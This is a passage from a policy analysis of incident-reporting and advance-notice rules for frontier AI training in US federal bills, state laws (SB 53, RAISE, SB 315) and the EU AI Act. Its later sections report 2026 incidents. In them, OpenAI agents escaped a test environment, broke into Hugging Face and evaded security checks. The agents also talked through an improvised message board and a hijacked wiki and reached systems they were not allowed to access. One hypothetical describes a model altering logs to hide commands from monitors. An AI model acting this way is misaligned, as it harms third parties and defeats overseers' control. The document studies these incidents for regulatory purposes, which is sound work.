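The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but counts fine-tuning along with the original run. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, so a company that only plans to train one would not yet have any duties (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

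A large developer would have to publish a safety framework within 90 days of first qualifying. If Heron 2's developer qualified when training began on 1 July, its framework would be due on 29 September, a month after the run ended. The developer would also have to register, but the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a registry of developers and does not mention their planned runs. Incident reports would be due within 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

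The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the model was still in training. But no one would have to tell the Secretary that training was planned. Independent verifiers with access to the largest developers' records could partly make up for this because they would have to refer an imminent risk within 72 hours, though only once they had found one.

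Trahan has been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Those disclosures might cover plans, depending on the text. As of 26 November, Trahan had published a summary but no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu's own bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to the same article.

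Other proposals also focus on incidents and releases. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces a bill with safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers, but does not mention notice of planned training. Anthropic's draft bill would require safety tests, public reports on new models and incident reports, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

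A few bills cover companies that are still preparing to train a model. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) counts a company as a developer if it is "taking steps to initiate a training run". The U.S. Senate text of a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses the same words. That language would cover Heron 2's developer before 1 July. However, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's main duty is to submit models for government testing before release. A definition that covers preparations gives officials early warning only if the bill also requires developers to report early.

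The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require government authorisation to develop certain advanced models, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Applying for authorisation would tell the government about a developer's plan, but many members of Congress who might accept a duty to notify would oppose a licensing requirement.

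The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to push for legislation on frontier models but says its scope and timing are uncertain while Trump remains president.

A proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could bring back something like the 2023 trigger. On 30 November 2026, he called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An assessment would serve as advance notice if the company had to file it with an authority before training, but if the company only had to keep it on file, the authority might learn of the run much later.

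In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). If the Bureau's rule had been in force and Anthropic had planned a run above the threshold by 15 October, the Bureau would have known about the run before the public did. But it could still have learned of the delay from the essay, because the next quarterly notice would not have been due until 15 January.

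## California's SB 53 and the other state laws

Anthropic had no duty to tell any state about its delayed training run either. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced models, but none requires a developer to report that a model is about to cross a threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers some developers because of the compute they intend to use, but they mostly have to report harm to the state after it has happened.

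### Which developers SB 53 covers, and from when

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute to train it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

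McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110. But SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into separate runs, as it might have under the proposed federal rule.

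SB 53 covers a company that "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations only once the company has started training. The Heron 2 run, for example, was approved on 16 April, starts on 1 July and crosses that threshold on 24 July. If Heron 2 is the company's first model of that size, SB 53 does not cover the company until 1 July, 23 days before the crossing.

A court would probably treat Heron 2 as a frontier model on 1 July, even though it is still in training. Nobody could ever have "initiated the training of" a frontier model if a model only became one on crossing 10^26 operations, so the legislature must have meant to include models still in training. The text could be clearer, though, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, that would exclude Heron 2 until it crossed the threshold, and the developer would not have to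 report an incident on 10 July.

If the company is large, it must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. SB 53 gives newcomers no grace period, while the federal FRONTIER Act allows them 90 days. A careful reader might therefore guess from a company's first framework that it has begun a very large training run. Established developers give no such hint, because their existing models already bring them under the law and their frameworks are already public. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report crossing the threshold, so California could learn that Heron 2 has passed 10^26 operations only when the developer releases it or has some other reason to mention it.

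By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how well a person can tell "before beginning to train or deploy" a model whether the law will apply, and it should aim for earlier determinations where possible. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria would suit a duty of advance notice well, but their purpose here is to help companies know whether the law applies to them.

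### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer of any size must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

| Incident | Harm required | Can the duty arise before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No |
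| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

All four require a report only after an incident, which is the latest of the possible triggers. Planning to train a model, forecasting its capabilities, starting training and crossing the threshold do not trigger a report.

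The bar for harm is high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The hospital attack in the Heron example would probably not qualify, even if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, because criminals directed the attack and it might well have injured fewer than 50 people.

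If a foreign intelligence service copies Heron 2's weights on 5 August, the developer does not have to report the theft to California under this heading until somebody is hurt. But the danger of a stolen model lies mostly in what the thief may do with it later, and a report that arrives after the harm comes too late to help the state prepare for it.

Deception by the model is the exception. Suppose the developer's engineers are using Heron 2 to write code inside the company, and on 10 September they find that it has been altering logs to hide commands from the monitoring software. If the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it by 25 September, even though nobody has been harmed and the model is months from release.

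That condition is hard to satisfy. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary prompted by the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that deception is hard to define when it depends on what an AI agent intended. The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish. They also note that a developer often has to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the incident meets the test, although the report is meant to produce that information.

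Employees can warn the state earlier than their employer must. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to wait for an incident, so a safety researcher could report during training that Heron 2 was likely to become dangerous and the company was not ready. But this protection binds only frontier developers, so if Heron 2 is the company's first model above the threshold, a researcher who reports in June, before training starts, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

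### Deadlines, confidentiality and fines

The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline concerns expected harm, but it applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, which generally means people have already been hurt, except in cases of deception.

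The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

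The public therefore does not know how many incidents, if any, developers reported to California in 2026. The lack of a published figure is weak evidence either way, because the law keeps individual reports confidential and the first annual report is not due until the new year. Even that report may contain little information, because it need not cover the summaries of internal use and the office may have to leave out details that would identify one of the few companies above the threshold.

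Only the Attorney General can seek a fine, which is capped at $1 million per violation. At the $1.80 an hour assumed for Heron, renting the chips for Heron 2 would cost about $259 million, so the maximum fine for hiding an incident is about 0.4% of the cost of the run. The penalty section also covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no revenue could train Heron 2 and would have to report incidents, but it would face no fine under that section for failing to report them.

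### Summaries of risk from internal use

The part of SB 53 closest to advance notice concerns unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office of Emergency Services in writing, a large frontier developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries cover possible future harm and can reach the state well before a model is released.

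Suppose the developer finishes training Heron 2 on 29 August, assesses the risk of using it internally on 5 September, sends its quarterly summary on 30 September and releases the model on 1 December. The state then learns about the risks 62 days before the public can use the model, which is useful. But Heron 2 crossed the threshold on 24 July, so the summary is 68 days late as notice of the crossing.

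The developer could instead give California 24 days' notice by assessing in June how it would use the finished model and including this in a summary on 30 June. The statute doesn't require this, because the duty concerns internal use of the developer's frontier models, and in June Heron 2 is only a plan. The statute also doesn't define internal use, so it is unclear whether training a model counts.

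The word "any" also weakens the duty. A developer must summarise any assessments it makes, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for them. The developer cannot simply stop making them, because its framework must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and it must comply with that framework. It writes the framework itself, however, and if it commits to little there, it has little to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company whose reporting duty depends on a risk assessment has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously.

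The company must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. These thresholds resemble the risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice, except that SB 53 does not require the company to estimate when it will reach the next one. Adding an expected date for each threshold would turn the framework into a forecast with little extra work, although the company could redact the dates from the published version to protect trade secrets or security.

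### The transparency report at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions, the languages and types of output the model supports, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

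The developer may publish the report at the moment of release, so California can first learn of the model when the public does. For Heron 2, that is 130 days after it crosses the threshold. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for developing or evaluating it, so a developer that keeps Heron 2 for its own engineers never has to publish the report.

### New York

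New York's legislature first chose an earlier trigger, then dropped it. It passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

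Under the original text, a developer had to report "safety incidents" within 72 hours. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that these included an increased risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously, its weights were released without authorisation or controls failed. Heron 2 was stolen on 5 August, so its developer would have had to report the theft by 8 August, even if no one had been injured. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the amended text, which instead uses California's four kinds of incident.

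The amendment also removed a rule that, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation. At the chip prices used for Heron, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold, so the rule would have caught some of the capable small models that compute thresholds miss. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million.

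New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. California's law, which uses the word "discovering", doesn't rule this out as clearly. If an incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report.

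New York also added registration, which for some companies would amount to limited advance notice. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The definition of a frontier developer includes the words "intends to use", as California's does. A company with revenue above the limit that trains its first frontier model in New York therefore becomes a large frontier developer on the day it starts training, and must have its statement on file by then. For Heron 2, that is at least 23 days before the model crosses the threshold.

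The state would learn little from the statement, which covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people but not the model, the size of the run or the date. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, so an established developer can train several larger models without filing anything new. The fine for having no statement is $1,000 a day, which would total $23,000 if Heron 2's developer waited until the crossing to file.

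According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no express territorial limit. A company that trained its first frontier model entirely in Texas could argue that it need not register under the RAISE Act until the model reached New York users.

The new office that administers the act, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), could plausibly ask developers, without new legislation, to list the training runs they plan above 10^26 operations. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. A developer might challenge such a rule because the act's examples of additional reporting concern information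 after incidents, plans and protocols for sharing, and copies of frameworks. But the list is explicitly not exhaustive, and the registration clause gives the office a second legal basis.

DIGIT is at an early stage. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae. That autumn, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the office's first full-time employee, a deputy director for the act, had recently been appointed. The financial regulator that houses the office had already assigned some of its own staff.

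### Illinois

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law to follow the same template and lists independent audits among its main additions.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer slightly differently, as anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with enough compute to meet the threshold. It omits the words "intends to use", which in California settle whether a developer is covered before it reaches the threshold. A developer could therefore argue that on 1 July it has used hardly any compute, so it is not covered until 24 July. But the definition includes initiating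 training, and no run has used 10^26 operations when it begins, so the result is probably the same as in California.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's main duties, including its own framework. The auditor sees unredacted documents and could learn about planned runs from them, but the audit report covers compliance and need not mention plans. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

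| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
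| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First public report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

(The Illinois fines come from the engrossed text of the same bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly before final passage.)

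The state laws also differ on which reports officials may share. New York may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries. If a summary sent to California showed that an unreleased model could break into military networks, it is unclear whether officials could pass it to the federal agencies best placed to respond. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions puzzling, because assessments of internal use are among the most likely sources of information about national security.

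### What SB 1047 would have required before training

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated developers before they trained a model, but Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53. It would have required developers to have several safeguards in place before training a covered model, including protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety and security protocol. The final version would also have required them to send a redacted copy of the protocol to the Attorney General before training.

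That filing would have given advance notice, though the bill did not call it that. Heron 2's developer would have had to send its protocol by 30 June, 24 days before the model crossed the threshold. The Attorney General would have learned that the company was about to start, and how it planned to secure and test the model.

An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), shows a second way to find out about planned runs. It would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety incident reports. It would also have required operators of computing clusters to have written procedures for when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, including for assessing whether the customer intended to deploy such a model on the operator's machines. Cloud companies often know about a large run weeks ahead because customers must reserve the chips. The draft's summary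 does not mention a duty to tell the state what operators find, so officials would still have had to ask for this information. This approach would also have missed developers that own their data centres.

SB 53 kept the safety document from this approach but dropped the requirement to have safeguards ready before training. The document, called a framework, must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights and responds to incidents, but the company does not have to file anything for individual training runs.

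### Events or expectations

The arguments for requiring incident reports are good ones, but they are poor reasons for leaving plans out of the reporting duty. Supporters of the present laws can argue that an incident is a fact, while an expected threshold crossing is a guess that may turn out wrong. A regulator can check an incident against logs and witnesses. California's legislature also found that incident reports enable monitoring of a model's impacts after deployment, and forecasts cannot do this. But a board resolution to buy 144 million chip-hours is also a fact, and it is easier to establish than whether a model used deception. The deception rule also depends on expectations, because the developer has to judge whether a future catastrophe has become more likely.

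A better argument is that a state would learn little from notices of compute crossings. OpenAI and Anthropic will presumably keep training models above 10^26 operations, and a fourth notice from the same company would mainly confirm that it is still doing so. Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or advanced capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. By that test, a forecast that the next model will reach a new level of capability is more useful than an operation count alone. Near misses are also worth reporting by that test, and Arnold and Llerena would have developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. Their proposals still mostly concern models that already exist.

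It is less clear whether a state should receive the notice. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. A disaster agency that learns in April of a run starting in July might have nobody able to test the model. Its files would attract spies, as with the federal scheme, but the quarterly summaries already do that. The lack of expertise is more serious. Letting states pass the notice to federal evaluators could reduce it, but in California and Illinois this would probably need a change in the law.

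The strongest reason for the narrow duties may be political. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training, and the governor vetoed it. New York weakened its own act to bring it closer to California's. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 President Trump also directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Legislators who wanted to pass any law had reason to ask only for what companies would tolerate. But requiring companies to list runs planned for the next six months in their quarterly summaries would add very little to what they already send. That requirement alone would leave the same gap as the federal proposal's quarterly notices, so the state would also need to bar developers from starting a run above the threshold before listing it.

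## What the 2026 incidents showed about unreleased models

A rule that made companies list their planned training runs would also cover models they never intend to release. One such model was behind the best-known AI incident of 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model used by only a few OpenAI staff.

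No law clearly required OpenAI to tell an authority about the research model in advance, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to report the breach afterwards.

### Who told whom

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model had attacked it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on the company's systems. On 20 July they connected this activity with the breach and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

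The European Commission heard at about the same time. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, had both informed them before the incidents became public, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported. Hugging Face had published its account on 16 July, so the officials must have meant that OpenAI informed them before its own announcement. That leaves about a day, between 20 and 21 July, when OpenAI could have told them, a week after the breach had ended.

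It is unclear whether this notification was a formal incident report, which the Commission distinguishes from other contact with a company. In September, a spokesperson said the AI Office knew about another OpenAI security incident, called RubyGems, and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Hugging Face, the victim, seems to have given the only early notice to a US authority that is on public record. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint once OpenAI had come forward. Neither OpenAI's July announcement nor the timeline in its technical report mentions telling any US authority. OpenAI may still have told one privately, since the timeline covers technical events.

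### Whether the AI Act required a report

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must report any serious incident, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". But Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development of a model before a company places it on the market. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes the same point about the research model, which was never on the market.

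The exclusion must be narrower than it looks, because otherwise nobody could owe an Article 52 notice until release. The Commission applies the systemic-risk obligations even before release if the company intends to place the model on the EU market. On this reading, the Act covers a model in training for an autumn launch but not an identical model that the company plans to keep for its own researchers.

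Officials then depend heavily on how the company describes the model. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the second model "pre-release", which suggests that it planned to release the model to customers. A week later, it added that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Both statements may be honest, since "pre-release" can loosely describe anything unreleased. But an official who wanted to know whether the Act covered the model in July would have got a different impression from each.

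The most convincing of three arguments that the breach was reportable anyway is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and others copied rows from private datasets. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, as seems likely, the exclusion for work before market placement no longer applied to it. OpenAI would have a weak defense if it replied that it was testing the model with reduced safeguards and without the filters that customers get, because removing a filter doesn't create a new model, and the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle.

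A second argument relies on a limit in Article 2(8). According to MLex (2026), the exclusion does not extend to testing in the real world, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out of a controlled environment. But OpenAI had planned a contained test, and the limit seems to have been written for developers who choose to test in the real world. A court might not extend it to an accident.

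Finally, the Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This interpretation would bring the research model under the Act whatever OpenAI intended. But it would stretch the ordinary meaning of "market", and a company couldn't tell beforehand which of its internal uses counted.

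Even if the Act covered the models, the incident had to be "serious". HSF Kramer points out that this depends on the consequences, some of which investigators were still establishing in July. Nobody died, but the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Whether this was serious harm to property is debatable. The Code of Practice sets a specific deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, so its drafters evidently thought a bad enough breach could count as a serious incident.

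Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Both conclusions seem right. If the research model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have rested on the two weaker arguments.

The AI Office has not published a ruling on the question. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent information requests to the two companies because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

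### Whether American state law required one

Arnold and Llerena discuss different laws from Bastians and Herbosch, although the two pairs are sometimes read as taking opposite sides. Arnold and Llerena say that reporting was arguably not mandatory under the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. Of these, only California's SB 53 was in force in July.

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require people to be hurt or a catastrophe to occur, so only the fourth, deception by the model, could have applied. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. They wrote that it would matter whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood Research, which examined the agents' behaviour for OpenAI, found a month later that the agents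 had evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they put less effort into avoiding humans. This finding makes deception easier to establish.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena considered this condition arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a contained setting and apparently hadn't contemplated an attack on a real company. The remaining condition is that the incident show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and they doubted that a breach with no injuries and limited financial harm would meet it.

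California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York's original text counted a failure of controls as an incident, so it would probably have covered the breach if the legislature had kept that wording and the law had been in force.

### Whether an authority would have known about the model

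No public record appears to show an Article 52 notification for the research model, though this is weak evidence because providers send these notices in confidence. OpenAI probably did not send one, since it says it never intended to release the model.

OpenAI's research model probably exceeded the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a leading model in 2026 would almost certainly have taken more than that to train. The AI Office could also have known about a related model. Developers often make several models by post-training copies of one pre-trained model in different ways. If OpenAI had notified the Commission of a training run for a planned product and then made the research model from the same run, the office would have known about the original but not the variant. There is no public evidence that this happened.

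Other schemes don't depend on the developer's plans for release. Under the rule the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, OpenAI would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, including one for an internal model. SB 53 also covers internal use. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using the research model internally, it owed California a summary, which could have arrived before July. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

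An Article 52 notice would have included an estimate of the research model's compute, but not what made the model unusual or dangerous. The model was unusual because OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent and to work well with other agents. It was dangerous in July because OpenAI was testing it with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that it could escape from.

### What an authority could have done

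Before August 2026, the AI Office could only engage informally with providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that the Office can now use in sequence, starting with demanding documents and information. The breach occurred three weeks before the Office could use any of them. An official who had learned of the research model in June could have asked OpenAI how it planned to contain the model, but OpenAI could have declined to answer.

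Informal engagement can also be slow. Swissinfo reported in July that the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over how to test its Mythos model, even though the model was already publicly known. The Commission wanted to test it without endangering essential infrastructure or revealing sensitive information to the company.

Outside officials also probably would not have foreseen an escape that OpenAI's own staff did not foresee. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. These signs were much more informative than a compute estimate. The table shows when an authority would have received reports of three of them if OpenAI had been required to report near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did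 not) within 5 or 15 days.

| Sign inside OpenAI | Report after 5 days | Report after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | 31 May, 41 days before the break-in began | 10 June, 31 days before |
| 27 June: an alert leads staff to similar activity, but they let the test continue | 2 July, 9 days before | 12 July, 1 day after it began |
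| 5 July: staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service | 10 July, 1 day before | 20 July, 9 days after it began |

The first report would have given an authority several weeks to ask questions and perhaps to warn others. The third would have helped only slightly, and only with the shorter deadline. On 6 July, OpenAI did tell one outsider, the software's supplier, about a flaw that its agents had exploited. It resumed its cyber tests the next day.

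These dates are optimistic, because someone at the company has to recognise a near miss before anyone can report it. On 27 June the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Even after 5 July, the managers responsible for security incidents did not grasp how significant the communication between agents was. A duty to report undefined "near misses" might have produced no report. The duty would work better if the law named the events to report, such as any unauthorised internet access by a model during a test.

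An authority could also have asked for notice of the test itself. Someone at OpenAI presumably decided to run its most capable models with reduced safeguards, and that decision is as easy to date as the approval of a training run. Such tests are routine, so a regulator would have to limit the duty, perhaps to models more capable than any the company has released. The notice could describe how the models would be contained and who would watch for an escape. It would report a risky activity rather than a threshold crossing, but officials would have received it before the incident, when they could still have tried to prevent it.

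### The German wiki and other late disclosures

The Hugging Face case moved fast once OpenAI understood its role. In other cases, the company seems to have delayed after it knew. During the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged roughly 18,000 posts there over two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers found the posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had established that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

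The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay.

Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company has 5 days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the 5 days run from when OpenAI connected its models with the Hugging Face breach, they would have ended on 25 July, and OpenAI met the deadline because the Commission had the notification by 23 July. For the wiki incident, "weeks" means at least 14 days, so even the 15-day deadline would have been about to expire or already past when OpenAI spoke publicly.

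It is unclear whether either deadline applied. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the event doesn't obviously fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. He points out that the Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they reassess their frameworks and update their model reports, but that their duty to report to the AI Office covers only serious incidents. A company can therefore have a legal reason to record such an event but no deadline for reporting it to anyone. Hennis suggests that OpenAI filed anyway partly because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

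Bot Mutiny also lists an OpenAI agent's access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A fair comparison with the wiki would require knowing when OpenAI discovered the access and when it told the Australian government.

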